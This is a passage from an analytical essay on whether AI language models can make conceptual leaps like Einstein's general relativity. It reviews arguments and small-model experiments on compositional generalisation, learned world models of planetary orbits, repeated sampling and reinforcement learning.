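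Zahavy argues that a system that learns by reducing its prediction error would have found almost no error to reduce. Measurements that supported the new theory, such as the bending of starlight near the Sun, came after Einstein formulated it. Zahavy also argues that rewarding a machine for simplicity would not solve this problem, because the simplicity Einstein achieved by bringing inertia and gravity under one principle was visible only afterwards. Einstein's search went through complicated and incorrect equations, and a system that preferred short descriptions might well have added the hypothetical planet Vulcan instead of curved space.

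This argument fits a machine trained on astronomical measurements better than it fits a language model. A language model's training error measures how badly it predicts text, and the text of 1911 includes physicists' complaints about forces that act across empty space. After training, the model can also propose hypotheses without changing its weights, so it does not need a large error in planetary data to do so. These objections do not apply to a different version of the argument, the learning-bias explanation, in which training would favour Newton's theory for the same reason it favours absolute time in the model of 1904.

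### What a model could do with Einstein's assumptions

Einstein began work on gravity in 1907. By 1913 he had a set of requirements for the new theory, of which Zahavy lists seven. The laws had to hold for accelerating observers, for example, and they had to reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak and speeds are low. With the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, Einstein came close to the right equations that year, but they discarded them because they wrongly believed that the equations failed this last test. The correction took two years. In their final form the equations are

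Rᵢₖ − ½gᵢₖR = −κTᵢₖ.

The left side describes the curvature of space and time, the right side describes matter and energy, and κ is a constant. From these equations, a physicist can calculate that the closest point of a planet's orbit advances on each circuit by an angle of

Δφ = 6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)),

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, a is half the long axis of the orbit and e measures how elongated the orbit is. For Mercury this gives about 0.10 arcseconds per orbit, or 43 per century.

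Zahavy concedes that a modern language model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the theory. He adds that current systems could in principle have found Einstein's 1913 mistake by systematically testing which assumptions to drop. On this view, a model could do much of the work done between 1912 and 1915, and the remaining obstacle is choosing the assumptions.

The most important of these was the equivalence principle, the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same effects within a small region. Einstein recalled starting from the thought that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity. In a related thought experiment, a physicist stands in a closed elevator that accelerates through empty space. Released objects seem to fall to the floor at the same rate, as they would on Earth. Zahavy calls this kind of reasoning manipulative abduction, the philosopher Lorenzo Magnani's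 term for forming hypotheses by acting on a mental model.

Part of this insight needs only algebra. In Newton's theory, a falling body at height x obeys

mᵢ d²x/dt² = −m_g g,

where mᵢ is the mass that resists acceleration, m_g is the mass that gravity pulls on and g is the strength of gravity. If the two masses are equal, then d²x/dt² = −g. An observer who falls alongside measures the height as y = x + ½gt², and d²y/dt² = 0. Newton's own mechanics therefore implies that falling bodies behave, for this observer, as if there were no gravity.

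Einstein went further and applied the principle to all of physics, including light. A ray that crosses an accelerating elevator looks curved from inside, so by the principle gravity must bend light too. Neither algebra nor the data of 1907 justified this extension. Still, applying a pattern from one part of physics to the rest looks closer to one-step generalisation than Zahavy's account suggests. The hard part was seeing that this pattern, out of all those in physics, was worth extending.

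### Architecture, data or training signal?

Zahavy describes language models as "structurally incapable" of the jump, which sounds like the architecture explanation, but his reasons mostly support other explanations. He cites the near-absence of prediction error, which concerns the training signal (what training rewards), and the absence of physical experience, which concerns the training data. He also cites the orbit experiment by Vafa and colleagues, which is evidence of a learning bias.

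His remedy raises the same doubt. He recommends world models, which are networks that simulate an environment, as long as they are physically consistent and let an agent intervene. He rules out Google's video generator Veo, arguing that it shows an apple falling only because apples usually fall in its training videos. He is more hopeful about Genie, a Google system that lets an agent act inside the simulated scene and could, in a future version, let it cut the elevator's cable. But Genie is also built from transformers. If a transformer could make the jump after training on interactive scenes, the obstacle for language models would be their data or their training.

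It is also unclear what the simulation would contribute. A simulator that follows Newton's laws would show weightless people in a falling elevator but not gravity bending light. One that included the bending of light would already contain the answer. Everyday video would not help, because the effect is far too small to see. Einstein's bodily experience had the same limits, so imagining a fall could draw his attention to a question but could not give him new evidence about light.

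In a 2022 paper that Zahavy cites, the computer scientist Yann LeCun similarly argues that current systems lack the internal world models they need to reason about physical reality. His criticism is broader than Zahavy's because it covers ordinary physical reasoning as well as scientific discovery. LeCun also proposes a different architecture, so if a system built to his design succeeded, it would be unclear whether the new architecture or the new kind of training was responsible. Training one architecture both with and without interactive simulation would be a better test of Zahavy's claim, but Zahavy reports no such experiment.

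Some formal limits on discovery do not depend on a model's architecture. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) examines the assumptions of an earlier theory about why language models state falsehoods. Under those assumptions, discovery is impossible for any learning algorithm. Since people make discoveries, a theory of discovery needs different assumptions. The paper suggests that true new statements lie on a small frontier of plausible conjectures, with a vast number of falsehoods beyond it.

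### Whether the jump needs a body

Zahavy's fifth step assumes that physical experience is necessary because Einstein used it. Zahavy's evidence for Einstein's method is largely Einstein's recollections. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (Gangloff, 2026), a reply from mathematics, cites psychological research in which people confidently gave false causes for their behaviour. Even if Einstein remembered correctly, he might have been able to make the same discovery another way.

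*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) reports one such route from Zheng-Xin's public reply to Zahavy. Richard Feynman later derived the equations of general relativity by assuming that a massless particle carries gravity and then applying special relativity and quantum theory. This route is largely deductive and does not require Einstein's elevator thought experiment. It was not available in 1915 because the quantum theory it uses did not exist. Feynman also knew which equations he was looking for. A result that requires a jump may therefore follow by calculation if one starts with different knowledge.

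Balani and Panda's own counterexample is Max Planck's proposal of 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in amounts

E = hν,

where ν is the frequency of the radiation and h is a constant. As they tell it, classical physics implied that a hot object would radiate infinite energy at high frequencies, and this contradiction forced Planck to adopt a new axiom. He did not need to imagine any bodily experience. They also say that he had no dataset to compress. Their own account makes this hard to accept, since it describes Planck trying throughout the 1890s to derive the observed spectrum. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, class Planck's early radiation formula with Kepler's laws, as an equation that fitted data before anyone had a principle to explain it.

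Balani and Panda reject the need for a body but still think that language models with fixed weights cannot make the jump at any scale. They argue that a false belief must carry a physical penalty for the system that holds it. They cite results in which accuracy fell from 100% to 17% as causal questions became harder, while the uncertainty in the models' output hardly changed. Any poorly calibrated system could behave this way, so the results do not show that a physical penalty is what the models lack.

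Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, distinguishes needing a body now from inheriting concepts from people who had bodies. Language models already inherit such concepts by training on what those people wrote and drew. Farmer's example is a July 2026 session with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. He showed the model a diagram of a theory about the lasting traces of gravitational waves and asked it to search the web for similar images and look for ideas in their sources. The model found that the diagram shared a drawing convention with maps of how mass distorts the images of distant galaxies. It then proposed that the two fields use the same mathematical structure, and checks within the session supported this.

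Farmer acknowledges that nobody has independently replicated the result, that a person supplied the search strategy and that the link may not be new. He has proposed a test with thirty figures but has not yet reported results. The example also concerns two structures that physicists had already defined, and Farmer limits his claim to inferences of this kind, which he calls identity abduction. This limit may matter less than it seems, since Balani and Panda suggest that the equivalence principle might count as identity abduction because it involved recognizing that two kinds of mass are the same quantity.

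### Contradictions as a signal

Zahavy grants that a model searching the scientific literature might notice a conflict between two established theories. In Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, light has a fixed speed, which is incompatible with Newton's absolute time. After 1905, Newton's theory of gravity also conflicted with special relativity, because Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance and special relativity has no instant that all observers share. Neither conflict depends on an error in the data, so they could give a system a reason to revise Newton's theory even when its predictions are nearly perfect.

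Zahavy answers that "identifying the error is distinct from generating the fix". A contradiction can show that some assumption is wrong without showing which one to change or what to replace it with. History supports this distinction. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a theory of gravity that also agreed with special relativity, but it predicted that gravity does not bend light.

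Shalyt and colleagues suggest using contradictions to guide a search. An AI system would propose temporary axioms, derive their consequences with algebra software, and revise the axioms when the consequences conflicted with each other or with data. No one has shown that this works on a problem as large as gravity. If it did work with an ordinary language model, that would support the search explanation, because the model would have needed only a better harness and more attempts.

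A smaller experiment tests whether models can abandon a favoured answer once they know it is ruled out. In *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026) gave fourteen models puzzles with part of a mathematical structure missing. In the simplest one, a hidden set lies between an input and an output with one element each, and the natural completion gives the hidden set one element too. The researchers then required an operation that changes the hidden set, restores it when applied twice, and leaves its links to the input and output unchanged. If the hidden set can have at most three elements, the only solution is to give it three, keep one fixed and swap the other two.

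On the main version of the test, three commercial models gave the natural completion in 106 of 108 trials without the extra conditions and the correct one in 159 of 162 trials with them. Across all fourteen models, only one of 13,300 answers under the extra conditions was the natural completion. So these models do not simply repeat a favoured pattern. But the researchers told them what the answer had to satisfy and what form it should take. For the model of 1904, the equivalent would be a question that rules out absolute time. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Einstein's leap also raises the question of how a model would propose the conditions and the space of possible answers itself.

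### Training that rewards agreement

The best-known complaint about the training signal comes from *The Einstein AI model*, a 2025 essay by Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face. Wolf writes that he was an excellent student but a mediocre researcher because he found it hard to question what he had learned. He thinks AI companies are likewise building "very obedient students". They test models on hard questions with known answers, whereas Copernicus had to contradict nearly everything in what Wolf calls his training dataset.

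Wolf does not claim that the architecture makes revolutions impossible. He calls for incentives that lead models to question their training data, and for tests on discoveries they have not seen. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed such a test, with training data that stops in 1911. Wolf also wrote that language models had not produced new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts. That is out of date, since Shalyt and colleagues describe an OpenAI model that disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős by combining techniques from two fields of mathematics. Wolf's standard for an Einstein-level result is higher, though. In mathematics, the new connection would have to open up an area of research.

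Shalyt and colleagues also believe that training pulls models towards consensus. They attribute this to both next-token prediction and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to give answers that people rate highly. These two causes should have different effects. A model that predicts text accurately should reproduce a minority opinion about as often as it occurs in similar text, so repeated attempts would eventually produce it. If human feedback is the cause, the same model should produce unconventional ideas more often before that stage of training than after it.

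### The case for scale and reinforcement learning

Optimists argue that an AI system could reach the right idea through search and learning even if human text doesn't contain it. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton observed that methods which build in human knowledge have repeatedly lost to methods that use more computation for search and learning. *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, a 2026 essay by Djajadikerta that takes this argument seriously, gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned chess by reinforcement learning, starting from the rules alone and playing millions of games against itself. Within a day it played at a superhuman level and made moves that experts considered highly original. It had no human games to imitate, so the originality must have come from search and reward.

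If the same approach worked in science, a lack of suitable text and a training bias towards consensus would both matter less. According to Wolf, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects AI to compress a century of scientific discoveries into five to ten years. Shalyt and colleagues consider such progress harder for theories that need a new principle or mathematical framework, and they know of no AI system that has produced one. But they also write that growing evidence suggests "no fundamental limit on AI creativity".

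Djajadikerta's main objection is that science has no equivalent of checkmate. Lorentz's theory and Einstein's explained the known data about equally well at first, so a reward for fitting experiments would not have favoured Einstein's. A reward for simplicity is not enough either. J. J. Thomson's model of the atom as a positive sphere dotted with electrons was wrong, even though it was simple and fitted what physicists knew.

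Human physicists had no formula for picking the right theory either, so a machine may not need one. It may only need to learn the judgement of good researchers. Shalyt and colleagues consider this judgement the main bottleneck, because estimating which ideas are worth pursuing is harder than producing new ones. Scientists rarely write down how they make such choices, so models have little direct training data for learning this judgement. On this view, missing data could explain a failure to make discoveries even in a model trained on every published paper.

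Gangloff doubts that better scoring would be enough. He divides mathematical invention into several abilities that probably cannot replace one another, and he thinks current systems do best when the problem already specifies what kind of object to look for. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves programs by repeated variation and selection, can search for a better construction of a type that someone has specified. Alan Turing, by contrast, had to see that mathematics could describe a clerk following written rules before he could define a computing machine in 1936. Gangloff does not think more data would help with this kind of invention, since language models have probably seen more records of mathematical practice than any mathematician has. He conjectures from the results so far that current systems can only recombine what they know. If he is right, such inventions are beyond them in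 principle, but a single clear counterexample could overturn the conjecture.

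## Experiments on small models whose training data is fully known

Gangloff's conjecture that current systems only recombine what they have learned is hard to test on a commercial model, because outsiders cannot check what it was trained on. Some researchers avoid this problem by training small models from scratch on data they generate themselves. They know exactly what the data leave out, so a correct answer to an omitted question cannot have been memorized. If the model fails, they can add the missing examples, train the same network again and see whether it still fails.

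The main difficulty is deciding whether the training data determined the right answer. If many answers fit the data equally well, even an ideal learner has to guess, so its failure comes from missing data. If one simple rule fits all the data and gives the right answer, a failure more likely comes from the way the model learns.

### Shifting and rotating letters

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, built a test of this kind, called DataAlchemy, from four-letter strings. Operation F1 moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, wrapping from Z to A. Operation F2 moves the first letter to the end of the string. Each training example names two operations, gives the string after the first one as an intermediate step, and ends with the answer. For example, applying F1 to APPL gives NCCY, and applying F2 to that gives the answer, CCYN. There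 are 26⁴ = 456,976 possible strings. The standard model has four layers, with roughly 50,000 weights in them, and represents each token with 32 numbers.

The researchers studied three kinds of shift between training and test. A task shift introduces new operations, new combinations of operations or new strings. A length shift changes the number of letters or operations. A format shift adds noise to the question. The table gives results for one task shift, in which every model had to apply F1 twice.

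| Operations in the training examples | Fully correct test answers |
|---|---|
| F1 twice | 100% |
| F2 twice, F1 then F2, F2 then F1 | 0.01% |
| F1 then F2 only | 0% |
| F2 twice only | 0% |

The last row shows little about how the model learns, because the label F1 never appeared in the training data, and nobody could tell from the label alone that it stands for a move of 13 places. The second row is more informative, since both operations were in the training data and only their combination was new. This is one-step generalisation as defined at the start, and the model failed at it almost completely.

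In the reverse of that test, Zhao and colleagues trained a model on every pairing except F2 with itself, and then asked it to apply F2 twice. It wrote the intermediate string correctly every time but got only 0.01% of the final answers right, so the error occurs in the second step. With APPL, for example, the model writes PPLA and must then shift it to PLAP. Applying F1 and then F2 to CCYN requires the same last step, because it also produces PPLA and then PLAP. The model had therefore already practised the step it failed, unless CCYN was held out of the training data.

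Missing facts are therefore an unlikely cause. In this model's training examples, however, a shift was always followed by a rotation of the letters, so a rule of rotating after every shift, whatever the second label, would have made no errors in training. Zhao and colleagues likewise observed that their models copied the most similar procedure from training. This fits the learning-bias explanation.

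Some correct answers also came from a wrong procedure. A model trained only on F1 then F2 got every answer right when tested on F2 then F1, but got every intermediate step wrong. The two operations give the same result in either order, so the model could follow the old procedure and still get the right answer. The researchers then added a third operation that reverses the string. Shifting APPL and then reversing it gives ALPP, while reversing it first gives PPAL. When a model was trained on shifting and reversing in one order, it got no answers right in the other.

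### What a few new examples repair

After the models failed, Zhao and colleagues trained them a little further on examples of the missing operations. A share of about 0.00015 was generally enough for rapid improvement. If this is a share of all 456,976 strings, it comes to about 69 examples. These are too few to include the answers for hundreds of thousands of other strings, so the model must have learned something general from them. The models needed fewer examples when the new operations were closer to the old ones.

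Zhao and colleagues call this kind of repair a patch because it slightly extends the range of familiar tasks without enabling the model to reason about new ones. That description is fair, since each new operation needed its own examples. But the repair is also evidence against the architecture explanation for these tasks, because the network could represent the missing operation and learn it quickly.

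It is harder to tell whether the examples supplied missing information or corrected a bias. When an operation's label was unknown, they supplied information that any learner would need. But for a new pairing of two known operations, they could have worked by contradicting a rule the model had learned, such as "rotate after every shift".

### Letters the model has never seen

Zhao and colleagues also tested strings containing letters that were absent from training, and accuracy fell from 100% to 0%. A worked example shows how much of this kind of failure to expect from any learner.

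Suppose a model trains only on strings of the letters A to M, and the task is always to shift the order of the letters and then rotate each one 13 places through the alphabet. It now receives NNNQ. Shifting gives NNQN, and rotating that gives AADA. The shift only rearranges the letters, so a learner that had found the general rule could apply it to any symbols. But the rotation replaces each letter with another, and the training data show that A becomes N and M becomes Z, but never what N or Q becomes.

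A clever learner might assume that no two letters turn into the same letter. The letters N to Z must then turn into A to M in one of 13! possible orders, or about 6.2 billion. A person would pick the right one by continuing round the alphabet. For a model trained from scratch on these strings, letters are arbitrary symbols, and nothing in the data shows that N follows M. The training data therefore lacks the information needed for the second half of the task, while a failure in the first half would point to a learning bias. A score of 0% for the whole answer doesn't distinguish between these two causes.

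Accuracy also fell to 0% when the test strings used familiar letters in new orders, for example BCDA after training on ABCD, so unfamiliar letters cannot explain that result. The model may have learned separately what to do with a letter in each position, which works as long as letters stay where they were in training.

### Length, noise and a theorem

Models trained on four-letter strings got no answers right for strings of two, three, five or six letters. They added or dropped letters to make their output four letters long. No training example contradicted the rule "always write four letters". When Zhao and colleagues packed the examples into blocks in a way that exposed the model to a range of lengths, it did better on new lengths.

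The noise tests are harder to interpret. In some, the researchers deleted letters from the question or replaced them with a meaningless symbol. If each letter has a 30% chance of disappearing, all four survive only 24% of the time, and nobody could reliably answer the other questions. Inserting extra symbols is a fairer test because it leaves the original letters in place, and it typically did the most damage, but the inserted symbol was also new to the model.

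Zhao and colleagues support their account with a theorem about any loss between 0 and B, where the loss measures how wrong an answer is. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss on the test is at most

R̂ + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

R̂ is the average loss on n training examples, and Δ measures how far apart the training and test distributions are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. The theorem sets an upper limit on failure, so it guarantees good results when the two distributions are close but does not imply bad results when they are far apart. With no overlap, the limit is at least 2B, which is more than the largest possible loss, so the theorem is compatible with both perfect answers and complete failure. The evidence for brittle reasoning therefore has to come from the experiments.

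### The coverage principle

Zhao and colleagues show that models fail on new combinations, but they don't show how much data would prevent this. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) work out which new combinations a learner can handle after seeing a given set of examples, if it generalises only by noticing that two pieces of input have the same effect.

A small example uses questions made of a person, a relative and a fact:

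- Anna, mother, birthplace: Lyon
- Ben, aunt, birthplace: Lyon
- Anna, mother, profession: doctor

Suppose a learner's training data says that Anna's mother and Ben's aunt both come from Lyon, and that Anna's mother is a doctor. If the learner treats "Anna, mother" and "Ben, aunt" as interchangeable because they share an answer, it can infer that Ben's aunt is a doctor, even though it has never seen that question. The inference is correct because they are the same woman, but the shared answer is weak evidence of that, since two different women could both come from Lyon.

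Chang and colleagues therefore call two pieces functionally k-equivalent if they share at least k contexts in the training data and give the same answer in all of them. The coverage of a training set is everything a learner can reach from a training example by swapping equivalent pieces, one after another. According to the coverage principle, if a learner can generalise only through such swaps, the training data don't constrain its answers outside the coverage. In the example, the profession of Carl's grandmother lies outside the coverage if she appears nowhere in the data.

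The researchers tested this with tasks of the form

t = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃),

where f₁ and f₂ are tables that assign a random symbol to each pair of symbols. They trained networks of the GPT-2 type from random weights and showed them only the inputs and the final answer t. With 50 symbols and 10,000 examples, the models learned new combinations much sooner when the training data held many pieces of evidence for the swap than when they held only one or two. If a question needed a table entry that never occurred in training, accuracy stayed at 2%, the level of random guessing.

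That last failure comes from missing data, because the tables are random and no rule connects a missing entry to the others. A larger model, a new architecture or a human mathematician would also score 2%. The result confirms the principle for this setting, but it is not evidence that transformers generalise less well than other learners.

### How much data combinations need

For the two-step task, Chang and colleagues derived a lower limit on the number of examples a learner of this kind needs. With |X| symbols, and ignoring logarithmic factors, it grows as

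|X|^(2.5 − 0.5/k).

The number of training examples needed grows as a power of the number of symbols. The exponent is 2 if one shared context is enough evidence and 2.25 if the learner needs two. The measured exponent was 2.26, so doubling the number of symbols required about 4.8 times as many examples. This exponent did not change noticeably as the models grew from 68 million to 1.5 billion weights. For a task with three steps, the measured exponent was 2.58, so doubling the number of symbols required about six times as many examples.

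These numbers are not as bad for transformers as they sound, because most of the growth in required data comes from the task. A learner has to learn a random table entry by entry, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of symbols, from 2,500 pairs for 50 symbols to 10,000 for 100. When the number of symbols doubles, any learner would therefore need about 4 times the data, and the transformers needed 4.8 times. It is unsurprising that larger models did not avoid this growth.

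Training on intermediate steps lowered the exponent for the three-step task from 2.58 to 1.76. Each step then becomes a separate lookup that the model can learn from direct evidence. The exponent cannot stay below 2 as the number of symbols grows, because the model must still see nearly every pair at least once. Within the range the researchers measured, however, changing what the examples contained helped much more than enlarging the network.

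Chang and colleagues describe two other ways to generalise, which their random tables deliberately exclude. A learner can use a property of the operation itself. For example, someone who knows that addition is commutative can get 7 + 3 from 3 + 7. A learner can also reuse one operation in several places, so that practice in one place helps in the others. Both can take a learner outside the coverage of its data. The principle of relativity is a property of the first type, and a physicist who adopts it can draw conclusions about situations that no experiment has covered. The coverage principle therefore allows a conceptual leap, but implies that a learner must start with or discover such a property to make one.

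### Success after much longer training

A failed test can also mean that training stopped too early. In grokking, a model fits its training examples long before it does well on new ones, then improves on the new ones after much more training on the same data. According to Chang and colleagues, Wang and colleagues reported grokking for two-step facts in 2024. The models came to combine facts in new ways without any added examples.

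This history shows that a model's early failure is not enough to infer that a fact was missing from its training data. The data and architecture stayed the same, so neither can explain why the model first failed and later succeeded. The model memorised the examples before it learned a rule that combined them, a learning bias that more training overcame.

In the experiments with random tables, accuracy on combinations with weak evidence rose slowly over 50,000 passes through the data, while accuracy on questions about missing table entries stayed at 2%. Continued training can therefore help to distinguish slow learning from a missing fact, although accuracy that has stayed flat might still rise with more training.

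A model that succeeds after long training may not have found the simplest rule. In a harder task from Chang and colleagues, the middle symbol x₂ affects the answer both through f₁ and directly through f₂. Models trained on 50,000 of about 61,000 possible combinations still fell clearly short after as much training as had been enough for the simpler task. One reached 96% after 36,000 passes.

The researchers then examined the model's internal activity. They found that it had a separate representation of the result of f₁ for each value of x₂, as if it had learned 50 special cases. They found no sign of a more compact solution, which would represent the result in the same way wherever it occurs. Learning special cases works if the data cover nearly every case, but each one has to be learned from its own examples. Increasing the model to 1.5 billion weights made no significant difference under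 the standard training.

### Testing what a model of planetary orbits has learned

Planetary orbits follow a deeper law that a model could find, unlike random tables, so the orbit study by Vafa and colleagues is a closer analogue of scientific discovery. They simulated ten million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the planets' positions. Half the sequences recorded positions every week and half every six months. As the opening section described, the predictions were almost perfect, but the model did not use the law of gravity when it had to predict forces.

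To measure this kind of failure, Vafa and colleagues designed what they call an inductive-bias probe. It is easiest to follow in another of their tasks, in which a walker moves left, moves right or stays still on a line of five positions. The walker starts at position 1, so "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2. The probe has four steps:

1. Train a model on many such sequences until it predicts legal moves.
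2. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and train the model a little further on a small sample of sequences with these labels.
3. Ask it for the labels of other sequences.
4. Repeat with new random labels, and compare the answers.

A model that has learned to track the position should give two sequences the same label whenever they end in the same place, even if it has seen only one of them with a label. Vafa and colleagues calculate two scores:

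same-state score = P(same output | same state),

different-state score = 1 − P(same output | different states).

Both are needed, because a model that always answered 0 would get a perfect same-state score. The table gives results for three architectures. LSTM and Mamba-2 update a running memory as they read, rather than comparing all positions with one another as a transformer does.

| Architecture | Same-state score | Different-state score |
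|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.782 | 0.921 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.617 | 0.864 |
| Transformer | 0.483 | 0.677 |

All three networks had predicted legal moves 100% of the time, but they had learned different things from the same data. A transformer is capable of tracking the walker, because the position is 1 plus the number of moves right minus the number of moves left, and transformers can count. The difference is in what training leads each network to learn.

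Experiments with the board game Othello suggest that the models instead learn which moves are legal next. When Vafa and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, it often got pieces wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right set of legal next moves. Further tests showed that all five architectures tended to confuse different boards that allow the same moves. The training task rewards predicting the next move, which doesn't require telling such boards apart.

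### The force laws that came out

For the orbit probe, Vafa and colleagues generated 100 sets of labels, all simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The model often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states.

The formulas that best described its force predictions did not resemble Newton's law, F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the formula was

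F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)),

in which distance plays no part. For another it was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). The researchers conclude that the model had a collection of separate rules of thumb, each of which worked for some of the data.

Part of this failure may come from missing information. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but that mass has almost no effect on its path, as with the falling bodies of the previous section. If the star stays fixed at the centre, the planet's positions therefore reveal very little about its mass. The comparison model that recovered Newton's law was given the masses. But missing masses are unlikely to explain the whole failure. In a smaller test on our own solar system, the researchers supplied 1% of the true forces. A learner that already used the inverse-square law should have been able to work out the missing factor for each planet from a few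 of those forces, but the transformer's predictions were still poor.

### Changing the biases of the orbit model

Liu and colleagues looked for the cause in how the original model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. An untrained network has no information about which tokens represent neighbouring bins, so it has to learn a map of space from examples. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model had done this only roughly, with an R² of about 0.86 between its map and the true coordinates. On that map, a circular orbit became four blurred clouds of points. The force depends on the square of the distance, so a model with a distorted map cannot calculate it accurately.

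More data and fewer bins both helped, but a wider network did not. In a simplified version of the problem, the map improved until each token was represented by about eight numbers, and hardly at all after that. The network needed so many examples only because its encoding had discarded the order of the bins.

Continuous coordinates provide the map from the start, but small errors build up as the model feeds its predictions back into itself, and the predicted planet soon falls into the star or flies away. Liu and colleagues trained the network to correct such errors by adding noise during training. With a suitable amount of noise, the continuous version predicted orbits better than the version with bins at every amount of data they tried.

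Even then, the network represented the force precisely only when it could see just the last two positions, and a short calculation suggests why. If r(t) is the planet's position and Δt is a small time step, then

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt².

The two positions supply the first two terms on the right, so the network only has to find the acceleration a(t), which is the force divided by the planet's mass. With a hundred positions, the network can continue the curve without calculating any force.

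The results therefore favour the learning-bias explanation, but they do not settle how much help a model can acceptably be given. Liu and colleagues chose a window of two because they knew that Newton's law needs no more. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work that gave more help: a network with Newton's laws of motion built into its design recovered the law of gravity. A physicist who did not know the law would have had no reason to choose either design.

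The two studies also use different tests. Liu and colleagues gave every star the same mass and used a single time step, so their network never had to infer a mass. They then searched its internal activity for a quantity that matched the force. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model would use the force in a new task, and they argue that a quantity can be readable inside a network without the network relying on it. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) makes the related point that, in language, representations with the right structure do not necessarily lead to the right behaviour. Finding the force inside the two-position network does not establish that the network would apply it to a comet or a falling apple. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that someone had to know what force was to look for it.

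### From small models to frontier models

Frontier models, the most capable systems currently available, differ from these networks in much more than size. They learn from a huge variety of text, get further training on reasoning, and can write thousands of tokens before they answer.

The best evidence that these failures also occur in larger models comes from Zhao and colleagues, who repeated DataAlchemy with Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B. These models have 8 and 14 billion weights and had already been trained on ordinary text. Both reached 100% accuracy on familiar combinations of operations. On new combinations of familiar operations, Llama got 8.52% right and the larger Qwen got 0.01%.

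After learning to apply two operations, both models scored 0% when asked to apply only one. This casts doubt on the conclusion that such models cannot reason. They cannot have lacked the knowledge, because a single operation is the first half of the task they had mastered. More likely, training on one rigid pattern had taught them to produce that pattern whatever the question. The experiment measures what a capable model learns from narrow practice, and is weaker evidence of what the same model could do if someone explained the operations in English.

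Lack of variety may be the most important difference. DataAlchemy has two or three operations, and a model that has seen three of the four pairings of two operations gains little from learning a general rule. With 100 operations there would be 10,000 pairings, and a model would have far less to learn if it learned each operation once instead of every pairing separately. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* claims that this kind of variety makes generalisation possible. If that holds at scale, a frontier model with the same architecture could succeed where a small one fails.

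Gaps in real data are also seldom as clean as those in a designed experiment. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) replaces the choice between seen and unseen with a continuous measure of how evenly the training data cover the parts of a task. It extends this analysis from GPT-2-type networks to Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3 8B. This kind of measure is better suited to models trained on the web, whose training data usually include most ideas, but some of them very rarely.

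Successes in small models generalize to larger models more reliably than failures do. If a transformer with a few layers learns to represent a force, then the transformer architecture does not itself prevent a model from representing forces. A larger transformer might still succeed where a small one fails, because of its additional layers, more varied data or anything useful it learned in earlier training. The exception is a failure caused by missing information, since no model of any size can infer an entry in a random table that it was never given.

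With frontier models, it is hard to tell which kind of failure one is looking at. Unlike the entries in a random table, much of what a scientist needs may follow from known facts by a route that no one has yet written down. Most of these experiments also judged a model by its most likely answer. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, normally used a setting that makes a model return almost the same answer every time, so they would have missed a correct answer that the model gives only rarely.

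## Repeated sampling and reinforcement learning as tests for hidden ability

Researchers can sample many answers to the same question to find correct ones that a model gives only rarely. They can also use reinforcement learning to make the model give those answers more often, although this training may also teach it something new.

### The arithmetic of rare answers

Suppose that a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

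pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.001, 100 attempts succeed about 9.5% of the time and 1,000 attempts about 63% of the time.

If a model fails all n attempts at a problem, then with 95% confidence its success rate is below about 3/n, because a higher rate would produce n straight failures less than 5% of the time. A thousand failures therefore make a success rate above 0.3% unlikely. But a model with a success rate of 0.1% would still fail a thousand times in a row about 37% of the time, and no number of failures can show that the rate is zero.

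A rare ability is even easier to mistake for an inability when an answer takes many steps. The opening section's chain of ten steps, each with probability 0.5, succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. A chain of thirty succeeds about once in a billion, and an examiner would need about three billion attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a success. If training raised the probability of each step to 0.9, the chain of thirty would succeed about 4% of the time. If a harness instead checked each step and let the model retry before going on, the model would need about two tries per step, or 60 in all. Checking intermediate work can therefore turn an apparent inability into a routine success without any change to the model.

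### What reinforcement learning changes

Many developers now train models for reasoning by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. In GRPO, a common version of the method, answer i receives the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where rᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the mean and standard deviation cover all answers to the same problem. If one answer in eight is correct, its weight is about +2.6, and each wrong answer gets about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem.

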